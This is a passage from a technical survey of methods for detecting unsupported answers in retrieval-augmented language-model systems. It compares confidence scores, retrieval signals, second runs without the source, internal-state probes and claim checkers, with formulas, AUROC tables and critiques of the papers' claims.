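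A high score indicates a conflict with the evidence, which is not always an error. If the examples were wrongly labelled "Wembley Stadium", a model that correctly favoured "Old Trafford" would get a high score.

Biau and Boyer also derive a rule for when to use the retrieved labels instead of the model's prediction. The system should switch if

$$\ell_r(x)+\zeta\,\big(1-w(x)\big)<\ell_{\mathrm{LM}}(x)$$

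Here $\ell_r$ and $\ell_{\mathrm{LM}}$ are the expected losses of the retrieved labels and the model, and $\zeta$ sets the penalty for distant evidence. Both losses depend on the true probabilities of the labels, so a working system could only estimate them.

Their main theorem shows that, as the memory grows, the reduction in discordance where the system makes this switch approaches the true probability of the most likely label minus the model's probability for that label. The theorem assumes that the examples come from the same distribution as the questions, that one label is uniquely the most likely, and that the true probabilities vary smoothly between similar questions. The number of neighbours must also grow, but more slowly than the memory.

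That difference can be negative. If the best label has a true probability of 0.7 and an overconfident model gives it 0.95, switching makes the predictions more accurate but raises the discordance by 0.25. A simulation with 2,000 stored points and three labels produced both increases and decreases in discordance.

In a real RAG system, the distances are retrieval signals, but documents don't come with labels, so something would have to read the passages to find the answer they best support. Measuring the probability the model assigns to that answer without the passages would also take a separate run, because passages in the prompt affect its probabilities.

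### Filtering passages and then checking attention

In *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (2026), Geissler, Carella and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems and Volkswagen use confidence and retrieval signals in separate steps. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions and twelve other datasets.

They first select passages by conformal prediction, a way of choosing a threshold with a known error rate. This requires calibration questions whose correct passages are known. With 99 correct passages and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the tenth lowest of their retrieval scores. A correct passage for a new question then has at least a 90% chance of scoring at or above the threshold. This holds only if the calibration and new passages are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change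 their joint distribution.

The guarantee covers the share of correct passages that pass. Geissler and colleagues also describe it as covering the share of passing passages that are correct, which doesn't follow. If a search returned 100 correct passages and 900 wrong ones, and 90 of the correct ones and 300 of the wrong ones passed, only 23% of the passing passages would be correct. On Natural Questions, about 75% of all retrieved passages passed.

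Exchangeability fails when the search often leaves the correct passage out of its top ten. The table shows how often at least one passage passed the filter, and the percentage of answers, with and without the filter, that a language model judged consistent.

| Dataset | Questions with a passing passage | Consistent, no filter | Consistent, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 97.9 | 74.5 | 78.8 |
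| ExpertQA | 93.7 | 53.0 | 59.5 |
| Natural Questions | 91.1 | 65.3 | 65.1 |
| FinQA (finance) | 75.8 | 59.7 | 49.5 |
| TAT-QA (finance) | 61.4 | 65.3 | 49.7 |

The filter helped most where retrieval already worked well and did serious damage on the two financial datasets.

The next step checks the answer using attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the one the model is about to write. For each of the $K$ passages $c_i$, Geissler and colleagues compute a lookback ratio from the average attention $A$ on different parts of the text:

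$$LR(c_i)=\frac{K\cdot A(c_i)}{A(\text{context})+A(\text{output})}$$

They average this ratio over the answer's tokens, separately for each attention head. A logistic regression trained on labels from GPT-3.5 then combines the averages into one score.

The score reached an AUROC of up to 0.77 on answers from the same group of datasets. The paper's abstract describes this as a 77% chance of detecting inconsistent answers, but an AUROC is not a detection rate. A version that included attention to the instructions and the question reached 0.82. Geissler and colleagues still prefer the version limited to passages, because the broader version may partly learn which subjects tend to have errors. Performance fell by up to 16 points on other groups of datasets.

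The attention values come from the run that produced the answer, but they are neither token confidence nor retrieval signals. Reading them requires access to the model's internals, and training the classifier requires labelled answers.

### Predicting whether the passages will help

Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, replace the retrieval score with a prediction of how useful each passage will be to a particular model. To create training data, they have the model answer each question from one passage at a time and compute the passage's utility:

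$$v=\frac{a+e}{2}$$

The accuracy $a$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and $e$ is an entailment classifier's score for how well the passage supports the answer. A small neural network learns to predict utility from the question and passage. For a new question with five passages, the confidence score is the highest utility predicted for any of them.

The table gives the average AUROC for correctness over six datasets. The middle column uses the probability the model assigns to "True" when it is shown ten other samples and asked whether its answer is correct.

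| Model | Perplexity | Asking the model | Passage utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

Passage utility beat perplexity in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. The advantage was largest on RefuNQ, which includes questions about things that don't exist. Perplexity scored 0.51 to 0.62 there, while passage utility scored 0.80 to 0.82. But refusals counted as errors, so part of this success may come from predicting when the model would decline to answer.

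The network does not take the answer as input, so its prediction, like a query-passage score, cannot distinguish between two answers to the same question. The method also needs training for each model and dataset, with a 72-billion-parameter model to grade the answers. When the training passages were ranked by entailment alone, the average AUROC on development data fell from about 0.80 to 0.72. Much of the method's value therefore comes from learning which passages lead a particular model to a correct answer.

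### Asking whether the passages are sufficient

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it contains enough information to give a plausible answer to the question. The answer need not be true, so a page that wrongly names Wembley as Manchester United's home ground would be sufficient.

A language model can judge this from the question and passages alone. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples, and FLAMe, a cheaper model with 24 billion parameters, agreed on 88%.

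Refusing to answer whenever the context is insufficient would lose many correct answers, because the models tested were right on 35% to 62% of such questions. Joren and colleagues used a logistic regression to combine FLAMe's label for whether the context was sufficient with the answering model's rating of its own answer. For the open model Gemma 2 27B, they obtained the rating by sampling 20 answers and asking the model five times whether the answer was correct. That many queries would be too expensive for commercial models, so they asked those models to state the probability that their answer was correct.

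They then compared accuracy with and without the sufficiency verdict when the system answered the same share of questions. On HotpotQA, adding the verdict improved accuracy by over 10% for Gemma when the system answered only the safest questions, and by over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of the questions. On Musique, whose questions require several facts, the verdict's weight in the regression was zero for Gemma, so adding it did not improve accuracy.

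Of these designs, this one is closest to the original idea of interpreting confidence in light of the passages, but it uses neither token confidence nor a retrieval score. Its goal is also correct answers, so a correct guess counts as a success even when the passages are insufficient to support it.

*SURE-RAG* (2026) relies even less on retrieval scores. It compares each claim in an answer with each passage and combines the verdicts. The retriever's uncertainty is only an optional input.

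| Design | Single-run signals used | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| AB-RAG with Qwen2.5-1.5B | Token probability, answer-passage similarity, reranker spread | Nothing |
| AB-RAG with Llama-3.2-3B or Claude Haiku | Similarity, reranker spread | Three sampled answers |
| Discordance, if applied to real documents | Distance from question to passages | A reader for the passages and a run without them |
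| Geissler and colleagues | Retrieval scores | Labelled passages and answers, attention values |
| Passage utility | None | A trained model that reads each passage |
| Sufficient Context | None | Self-rated confidence and a second model |

### What a given AUROC means in use

An AUROC can sound better than the detector would feel to someone using it. Suppose the risk scores of good and bad answers follow two normal distributions with the same variance, and the threshold flags 10% of good answers. The share of bad answers caught is then

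$$\text{catch rate}=\Phi\big(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUROC})-1.28\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The next table assumes that one answer in ten is bad. Its last column gives the share of good answers that the detector would have to flag to catch 90% of the bad ones.

| AUROC | Bad answers caught | Flags that are right | Good answers flagged to catch 90% |
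|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 0.64 | 22% | 20% | 78% |
| 0.77 | 41% | 31% | 59% |
| 0.90 | 70% | 44% | 30% |

Ansari and Agrahari's combination of token probabilities and semantic drift achieved an AUROC of about 0.64 on RAGTruth. Among 1,000 answers, 100 of them bad, it would catch 22 bad answers, miss 78 and raise 90 false alarms. Even with an AUROC of 0.90, more than half of the flags would be false alarms.

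Real scores are rarely normally distributed, so these are rough guides. A score with a modest overall AUROC could still catch a small group of bad answers with few false alarms if it assigns them very high risk.

### When two answers have the same signals

In the earlier example, a model gives 1910 as the year Old Trafford opened, with the same probability whether or not the passage includes the date. If the similarity and reranker scores are also the same in both cases, any rule based only on those numbers must treat the supported and unsupported answers alike. A more flexible formula or a larger training set would not change this.

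Exact ties are uncommon, but overlap has a similar effect. Let $\pi(s)$ be the share of bad answers among those with signals $s$. No rule that sees only $s$ can have an error rate at that point below

$$\min\big(\pi(s),\,1-\pi(s)\big)$$

If 30% of the answers with the same confidence and retrieval scores are unsupported, the best rule based on those scores accepts them all and is wrong 30% of the time. More training data can help estimate that rate, but identifying the unsupported answers requires another source of information.

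How much good and bad answers overlap in practice depends on the model, the questions and the signals. This limit doesn't determine the overlap, and only experiments can measure it.

### What theorists have proved

Some theoretical results address different problems from this one, although their titles suggest a general answer. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask whether a detector can determine if a model ever produces a false statement. The detector sees an endless list of true statements, can check whether the model would produce any given statement, and must eventually settle on the right answer.

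They prove that this is possible exactly when a learner could eventually identify the full set of true statements from the same list. For many collections of possible truths, no learner can. Suppose the model produces every statement in a numbered series, and either all of them are true or only those up to some unknown number are. After statements 1 to 1,000 have appeared on the list, the detector cannot determine whether any later ones are true. If the list also includes labelled false statements, detection becomes possible for every countable collection of possible truths.

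The theorem allows unlimited time and computing power and assumes the model receives no prompts. It applies to a model's entire output, so it doesn't show that detecting one unsupported answer is impossible. Two practical methods, passage utility and the attention classifier, both learn from graded answers, which is at least consistent with labelled errors being helpful.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) presents a proof that every model in any enumerable list must make errors. The proof constructs a set of correct answers that differs from each model's output on at least one input. It doesn't establish how common these errors are or whether a detector could find them.

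Other results concern token confidence more directly. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts heads with 50% probability. The model may have learned that the coin is fair, or it may lack the information to predict which way a biased coin leans. The prediction is well calibrated in both cases, so good calibration doesn't show whether the model is missing information.

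They prove that a model can reveal the difference if it learns to predict pairs of independent answers to the same question and is well calibrated on those pairs. The variance of the true probability around the model's prediction is then

$$V(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x)\,\big(p(y\mid y,x)-p(y\mid x)\big)$$

where $p(y\mid y,x)$ is the probability of $y$ after the model has seen $y$ as another person's answer. If a coin is equally likely to land heads 90% or 10% of the time, seeing one head raises the probability of another from 0.5 to 0.82, so $V$ is 0.16. For a coin known to be fair, the probability stays at 0.5 and $V$ is zero. The method requires training data with two independent answers per question, which ordinary token probabilities do not provide.

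Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove both a positive and a negative result about a model's probability distribution $p$ over answers with different meanings. They compare it with the true distribution $p^*$ and define the model's error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\Vert p)=\sum_y p^*(y)\ln\frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}$$

If each question has only one valid answer, high entropy guarantees a large error, because the model cannot be giving that answer a high probability. Low entropy makes a small error likely if the model's average loss is low. For example, suppose the average loss is 0.3 and the model gives some answer a probability of at least 0.9 on 80% of questions. The theorem then guarantees that at least 84% of those confident predictions are correct. The other 16% could still be wrong, which is consistent with the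 stable, high-certainty mistakes found in experiments.

The guarantee no longer holds if several answers may be valid. Tomov and colleagues prove that, for any distribution a model assigns over $K$ answers, one possible truth gives the model an error of zero and another gives it an error of at least $\ln K$. Suppose a model divides its probability equally between profits of 3.7 and 4.1 billion dollars. If the two figures are equally valid, the model's error is zero. If only 3.7 billion is valid, the error is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Any score computed only from the distribution is the same in both cases, so it cannot show which error is the real one.

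This proof covers only scores computed from the distribution alone, so it does not rule out combining the distribution with retrieval signals. It concerns the true answers, not whether a source supports them, and it doesn't establish how often the two cases occur. On two new datasets of questions with several valid answers, Tomov and colleagues found that existing methods performed close to chance.

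*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that adding information about ambiguity to uncertainty scores improved error prediction for every model and dataset tested, with an AUROC of up to 0.904 on TriviaQA. Some detectors needed training questions labelled for ambiguity, and the experiments did not include retrieved passages, which can add further ambiguity.

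## What further information does separate the two kinds of answer?

Running the model over the same answer with the source removed clearly helps, as does using a separate model, a checker, to compare the answer with the source. Measuring the model's internal activity, or a second model's internal response to the answer, can also help. All of these methods require more resources than single-run signals, and several work only with open-weight models.

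### A second run without the source

The second run doesn't produce a new answer. The model computes the probabilities of the original answer's tokens again, this time without the passages in the prompt. For a question $q$, passages $c$ and an answer $r$ of $N$ tokens, the average change is

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln\frac{P(r^n\mid r^{<n},q,c)}{P(r^n\mid r^{<n},q)}$$

This is the logarithm of the ratio of the perplexity without the passages to the perplexity with them. The table gives made-up probabilities for three short answers, each treated as a single token. Token confidence from the original run could not distinguish these answers.

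| Answer | What the passage says | Probability with passage | Probability without | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Garman" runs Amazon Web Services | Garman holds the post | 0.95 | 0.02 | 3.86 |
| Old Trafford opened in "1910" | Nothing about the date | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Old Trafford opened in "1910" | It opened in 1910 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

The comparison shows that "Garman" came from the passage and that the model would have answered "1910" anyway. It cannot show whether the passage supports "1910", because the last two rows are identical.

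A source can also affect an answer without supporting it. If a passage gives one year for the start of building work and another for the opening, Δ can still be large when the model picks the wrong year.

Longer answers create another difficulty because the second run keeps the answer's earlier tokens. Without the passage, "Matt" may be an unlikely start, but once "Matt" is in the text, "Garman" may be easy to predict. The surname then seems not to depend on the passage. *CORTEX* (2026) addresses this by tracking how information from the documents reaches a token through earlier ones. It compares the model's internal representations with and without the documents, so it needs access to more than token probabilities.

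Some systems use the same comparison to change an answer as the model writes it, by favouring tokens whose probability rises when the passages are present. In *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026) point out that token confidence cannot show whether a document is sufficient to answer the question. They therefore ask the model whether each document is sufficient and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which takes one extra pass per document. Their method combines the result with token confidence and gave the best answers in 28 of 30 settings, but they did not test it as an error detector.

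### How LUMINA works

Yeh and colleagues' detector, LUMINA, replaces the source with unrelated documents instead of removing it. It also measures how each prediction forms inside the model.

LUMINA first runs the model over the answer twice, once with the retrieved documents and once with documents from another question. At each position, this gives two probability distributions for the next token, $P$ and $Q$. The distance between them is the maximum mean discrepancy, which takes account of how similar the tokens are:

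$$E_t=\sum_{u,v}\big(P(u)-Q(u)\big)\big(P(v)-Q(v)\big)\,k(u,v),\qquad k(u,v)=\frac{1+\cos(u,v)}{2}$$

Suppose only two names are possible. Their probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05 with the retrieved documents, and 0.05 and 0.95 with the unrelated ones. If the cosine similarity between the names' embeddings is 0.4, the distance is 0.9² × 0.6, or about 0.49. If the similarity is 0.9, the distance is only 0.08. A switch between two tokens with similar embeddings, as the tokens for two different years may have, therefore produces a smaller distance.

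The other measurement uses the logit lens, a technique that converts the hidden state at each layer of the model into a probability distribution over the vocabulary. Let $p_l$ be the probability at layer $l$ of the token that the model finally ranks first, and $H_l$ the entropy of that layer's distribution. For a model with $L$ layers, the internal knowledge score is

$$I_t=\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L-1} l\,\big(1-\min(p_l/p_L,\,1)\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{L-1} l/H_l}$$

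The numerator is large when the prediction forms in the later layers. In a four-layer model with a final probability of 0.9, probabilities of 0, 0.09 and 0.45 in the first three layers give a numerator of 1 + 1.8 + 1.5 = 4.3. Probabilities of 0.45, 0.81 and 0.9 give 0.7. Yeh and colleagues interpret a late-forming prediction as a sign that the model is adding knowledge from its training. They scale the score down if the answer's token was not the model's first choice.

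A token's risk is half its internal knowledge score minus half the distance $E_t$, and the answer's risk is the average over its tokens. The table compares LUMINA's AUROC with perplexity's.

| Model | RAGTruth, perplexity | RAGTruth, LUMINA | HalluRAG, perplexity | HalluRAG, LUMINA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.71 | 0.74 | – | – |
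| Mistral-7B | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.99 |

The gain was large for the Llama-2 models but only 0.03 for Llama-3-8B. That figure is uncertain, because the full LUMINA method scored 0.770 rather than 0.745 for the same model in a separate test of its components. The HalluRAG results again depend on very few unsupported answers, and length-normalised entropy did about as well there for Llama-2-7B.

Combining the two measurements worked better than either alone for all four models, so the comparison between runs accounts for only part of the gain.

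Averaging over tokens remains a weakness. GPT-5 classified 50 errors that LUMINA had missed and attributed 64% of them to the low scores that summaries tend to get because most of their text follows the source. It also attributed 24% of 50 false alarms to poor documents, which sometimes led the answering model to reply that it could not answer.

LUMINA requires no training and no extra samples. It took 0.5 to 0.9 seconds to score an answer of about 150 tokens on one Nvidia H100 processor.

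### Correcting uncertainty with a checker

A checker looks for support directly. MiniCheck, a model fine-tuned for this task, gives a score from 0 to 1 for how well a document supports a piece of text. Soudani and colleagues used it to correct the uncertainty scores that had failed their five conditions:

$$U'=\big(1.20-0.05\,A-0.05\,R_1-0.90\,R_2\big)\,U$$

$A$ measures how closely the answers written with and without the passage agree. $R_1$ measures how strongly the passage supports the answer written without it, and $R_2$ measures how strongly the passage supports the final answer. Soudani and colleagues chose the weights on separate validation questions.

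If the passage did not change the answer, $A$ is 1 and $R_1$ equals $R_2$. A support score of 0.95 then multiplies the uncertainty by 0.25, and a score of 0.05 multiplies it by 1.10. With these scores, two answers with equal semantic entropy get uncertainties that differ by a factor of more than four. Nearly all of this difference comes from $R_2$, because the other two terms together can change the multiplier by at most 0.10.

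The next table shows AUROCs for Llama2-chat with passages from a dense retriever. The "run comparison" column replaces MiniCheck with the share of the answer's tokens whose probability distribution changed noticeably when the passage was removed. The column after it uses a general entailment classifier.

| Score | Questions | Uncorrected | Run comparison | Entailment classifier | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
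| Semantic entropy | NQ-open | 0.675 | 0.671 | 0.698 | 0.759 |
| Semantic entropy | TriviaQA | 0.734 | 0.727 | 0.747 | 0.798 |
| Semantic entropy | PopQA | 0.638 | 0.626 | 0.679 | 0.725 |
| Predictive entropy | NQ-open | 0.649 | 0.654 | 0.672 | 0.699 |
| Predictive entropy | TriviaQA | 0.682 | 0.693 | 0.694 | 0.719 |
| Predictive entropy | PopQA | 0.616 | 0.630 | 0.631 | 0.643 |

MiniCheck, which checks for support, raised semantic entropy's AUROC by 0.06 to 0.09. The run comparison, which simply counts affected tokens, was much less useful. It slightly improved predictive entropy but made semantic entropy perform worse on all three datasets.

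The correction seems to work mainly by lowering the uncertainty of right answers. On NQ-open, semantic entropy fell after the model read the passage for 88% of unchanged right answers with the correction, compared with 77% without it. Semantic entropy should rise for unchanged wrong answers, but it rose for only 33% of them with the correction and 34% without it. That share stayed at 32% on PopQA and improved only on TriviaQA, from 36% to 50%.

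These AUROCs measure correctness, so the gain depends on the passages usually being right. The method also requires a lot of computation. Semantic entropy already takes ten samples, and the correction adds an answer generated without the passage and three comparisons between texts. The main results don't include MiniCheck's score alone, so they don't show how much the ten samples contribute.

Other checkers can do much worse. Yeh and colleagues tested RefChecker, which uses one language model to extract claims and another to compare them with the source. Its AUROC on RAGTruth was 0.57 to 0.64, which was 0.17 to 0.22 below LUMINA's for the same models.

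### Scoring supported and unsupported claims differently

A user who wants true answers may not want a system to reject a correct claim just because the source omits it. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, designed a method called FRANQ for this purpose. It estimates the chance that a claim is true as

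$$\mathrm{FRANQ}=s\,u_{\text{supported}}+(1-s)\,u_{\text{unsupported}}$$

The support score $s$ comes from a checker called AlignScore. For long answers, $u_{\text{supported}}$ is the claim's probability with the source in the prompt, and $u_{\text{unsupported}}$ is its probability without the source.

Suppose the passage doesn't give Old Trafford's opening date, so "1910" has a support score of 0.1. If the model gives "1910" a probability of 0.95 with the passage and 0.90 without it, FRANQ's score is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.90, or about 0.91. If the probability without the passage were only 0.05, the score would be 0.14. FRANQ can therefore accept an answer that the passage doesn't support if the model gives it a high probability without the passage.

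For short answers, Fadeeva and colleagues replace the claim probabilities with two measures of agreement among samples. In the main version, they also use labelled answers to convert each measure into a probability, separately for supported and unsupported claims.

The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over four sets of short factual questions. The area is higher when a method flags more of the wrong answers and raises fewer false alarms. A random score would get an area roughly equal to the share of answers that are wrong.

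| Model | Mean token entropy | AlignScore alone | Best method other than FRANQ | FRANQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.594 | 0.415 | 0.629 | 0.631 |
| Falcon 3B | 0.613 | 0.666 | 0.705 | 0.711 |
| Llama 8B | 0.640 | 0.432 | 0.640 | 0.647 |
| Gemma 12B | 0.423 | 0.376 | 0.474 | 0.496 |

FRANQ beat mean token entropy, a single-run signal, by 0.007 to 0.098, but it never beat the best alternative by more than 0.022. AlignScore alone did worse than token entropy for three of the four models, so how well the retrieved text supported an answer was often a poor guide to whether the answer was correct. The results were less consistent on long answers. For Llama 8B, maximum token entropy scored 0.102, compared with 0.081 for the best version of FRANQ.

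The run without the source helped most when the source was wrong. In one test, GPT-4o rewrote half the passages to include plausible errors. Fadeeva and colleagues then used the probability without the source for supported claims as well. With Llama 3B, FRANQ scored 0.813 and AlignScore scored 0.659. The probability without the source scored 0.801 on its own, so it accounted for most of FRANQ's performance.

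FRANQ added about 1.7 seconds to the 2.2 seconds that Llama 3B took to answer a short question. FRANQ's performance levelled off at about 120 labelled examples for short answers and 300 for long ones.

### Checking one claim at a time

A single score for a whole answer can hide one false claim among several true ones. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks each claim separately. In its example, a company's documents describe a 14-day free trial. The trial is open only to new users, who must verify their identity and can request one seven-day extension. A model's answer about the trial contains five claims.

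| Claim in the answer | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The policy applies to all users | Contradicted |
| Verification is not required | Contradicted |
| The free trial lasts 14 days | Supported |
| Verified new users can extend the trial once, by seven days | Supported |
| The trial includes priority email support | No evidence |

A language model first splits the answer into claims without seeing the source. It then compares each claim with overlapping sections of the source, each 25 sentences long, and finally with the whole source. The last step can confirm a claim like the one about the extension, whose evidence comes from three separate sentences. One contradicted or unsupported claim is enough to flag the answer.

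With GPT-4o mini as the language model, RT4CHART caught 92% of the faulty answers in a relabelled version of RAGTruth, and 78% of its flags were right. A commercial checker from Vectara, which gives each answer one score, caught 61%, and 89% of its flags were right. On a smaller set of 408 answers, RT4CHART caught 72%, while a single direct prompt to GPT-4o mini caught 63%. Splitting the answer into claims therefore gave a moderate gain over asking the same model directly. The full procedure cost about one US cent per answer.

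RT4CHART was much worse at labeling contradictions correctly. It labeled only 41% of the answers that contradicted their source as contradictions, though its high overall catch rate suggests it flagged many of the others for lack of evidence.

Some RAGTruth answers that counted as supported in the earlier tests of perplexity and LUMINA were probably unsupported, because the original annotators missed many errors. They marked 86 faulty stretches of text in the 408 answers, and a later review found 865. In the larger set, the number of faulty answers rose by 68% under the new labels. In one error the annotators missed, the source reported that an illness had affected 95 passengers and 5 crew, 100 people in total, but the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew".

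The relabelling may favour checkers built from language models, because a language model chose which answers in the larger set the authors would review. But Yu and colleagues inspected 70 answers the model had not selected and found more than 98% of the labels correct.

### What the model's internal states add

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) needs no second run. It uses two components of a language model that seem to have different roles. Some attention heads copy information from earlier text, while feed-forward layers store much of what the model learned in training.

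For each answer token and attention head, ReDeEP selects the 10% of source tokens that get the most attention. It averages their final hidden states and computes the cosine similarity between that average and the answer token's hidden state. High similarity suggests that the model used the text the head attended to. To measure how much stored knowledge contributes, ReDeEP applies the logit lens before and after each feed-forward layer and computes how much the predicted distribution changes. The risk score rises with this change and falls with the similarity.

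In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher average similarity for sound answers than for faulty ones. The later feed-forward layers moved the prediction further in faulty answers. Sun and colleagues also interfered with the components most related to errors by adding noise to the attention heads and amplifying the feed-forward layers. This made sound answers less probable than the same interference with other components did, which is evidence that these components help produce sound answers.

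When Yeh and colleagues tested ReDeEP, its AUROC was 0.73 to 0.81 on RAGTruth, close to LUMINA's and slightly higher for Llama-3-8B. On HalluRAG it reached only 0.68 to 0.79. Users must choose ReDeEP's attention heads and layers for each model and dataset, which may explain why it does less well on some data. It took slightly longer than LUMINA, at 0.7 to 1.2 seconds per answer, despite needing only one run.

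Later methods change what these measurements cover. *SEReDeEP* (2025) bases them on estimates of semantic entropy, and *TPA* divides each token's probability among seven sources, including the question and the answer's earlier tokens.

A probe on the final token's hidden state is a simpler alternative, but unlike LUMINA, it must be trained on labelled answers. In the same tests on RAGTruth, it had an AUROC of 0.65 for Llama-2-7B, 0.83 for Llama-2-13B and 0.81 for Mistral-7B.

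### Probes on a second model

A model's own internal states may contain little sign of an error that it makes every time, but a different model may not make that error. Tan and colleagues looked at questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer in every sample. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of them.

Their cross-model method gives the finished answer to this second model, the verifier, and trains a probe on the verifier's hidden states. It then combines the result with that of a probe on the original model:

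$$\text{score}=(1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{original}}+\lambda\,s_{\text{verifier}}$$

$\lambda$ was chosen on validation data. For errors that the original model repeated in every sample, adding the verifier raised the mean AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86 across four models and two datasets. When the probes were trained on one dataset and tested on the other, adding the verifier raised the mean AUROC from 0.75 to 0.83.

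The best value of $\lambda$ depended on the verifier. The next table covers Qwen2.5-7B's answers to SciQ questions, on which the original model's probe alone had an AUROC of 0.825.

| Verifier | Best λ | Verifier alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |

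With the larger verifiers, the original model's probe contributed almost nothing. Part of the gain may come from the larger models containing more scientific knowledge. But the 3-billion-parameter verifiers, which were smaller than the original model, also helped, so using a second model has some value apart from its size.

These questions came without a source, so the results are about whether the answers were correct, not whether a source supported them. The method needs one pass through the verifier and enough labelled answers to train both probes.

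### How often checkers are wrong

Checkers are models too, and their measured error rates are high enough to matter. For *Averaging Bias* (2026), an annotator labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries by hand. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark, and Llama-3.1-8B disagreed on up to 29%.

Such errors add up when one flagged sentence is enough to flag the whole answer. If a checker has a 12% chance of wrongly flagging each supported sentence, and its errors are independent, a fully supported five-sentence answer has a 47% chance of being flagged.

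Accuracy also varies with the text. In *InFi-Check* (2026), MiniCheck scored from 72.9 to 91.0 out of 100 on six benchmarks. LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark for claim checkers, includes a set of news summaries on which the best score is 76.45, according to *GauntletScore* (2026). The six systems with the highest overall averages scored only 63.9 to 67.8 on that set.

A checker can also be more reliable when it gives one verdict than when it gives another. Fadeeva and colleagues had GPT-4o label claims using web search. It was right about 90% of the time when it called a claim true, but only about 40% of the time when it called one false or unverifiable. Manual review of the doubtful claims raised overall accuracy from 78% to 91% for one model's answers. Human annotators sometimes disagreed too, and comparing their labels gave an accuracy of 0.87.

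Even so, an imperfect checker can be far more informative than token confidence. A checker that misjudges 12% of supported texts and 12% of unsupported ones has an AUROC of 0.88. If both error rates rise to 29%, the AUROC is still 0.71. Perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.58 on RAGTruth questions in Ansari and Agrahari's tests, although whole answers may be harder to judge than single sentences.

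Even a perfect check against the source would pass an answer that repeats the source's false claims, which is why AlignScore did much worse than FRANQ on the altered passages.

### Which methods need open weights

The newest commercial models still make unsupported claims. *GauntletScore* cites Vectara's October 2026 test of summaries, in which the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had error rates of 6.5% to 19.2%, compared with 5.6% for GPT-4.1, from April 2025. Methods that need only text can check any of these models, but other methods need access that the developer may not have.

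| Method | What it needs from the answering model | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Δ with and without the source | Probabilities for a supplied text | One extra pass |
| LUMINA | Internal states | Unrelated documents |
| ReDeEP | Internal states | Labelled answers to choose heads and layers |
| Cross-model probe | Internal states | An open verifier and labelled answers |
| FRANQ, long answers | Probabilities for a supplied text | AlignScore and labelled claims |
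| MiniCheck correction | Sampled answers, and token probabilities for entropy | MiniCheck and an answer without the source |
| RT4CHART | Text only | Several calls to a language model |

To compute Δ, the second run has to score the original answer, so token probabilities for newly generated text are not enough. In practice, this usually requires an open-weight model.

The MiniCheck correction can work without token probabilities. Soudani and colleagues also applied it to a score that measures only how similar ten sampled answers are in meaning. The score's AUROC rose by 0.08 to 0.10, to 0.74 on NQ-open, 0.78 on TriviaQA and 0.72 on PopQA.

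An open model can also stand in for the model that wrote the answer. Yeh and colleagues ran LUMINA with Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B on RAGTruth answers from seven models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found fairly stable performance. The score still measures the open model rather than the one that wrote the answer.
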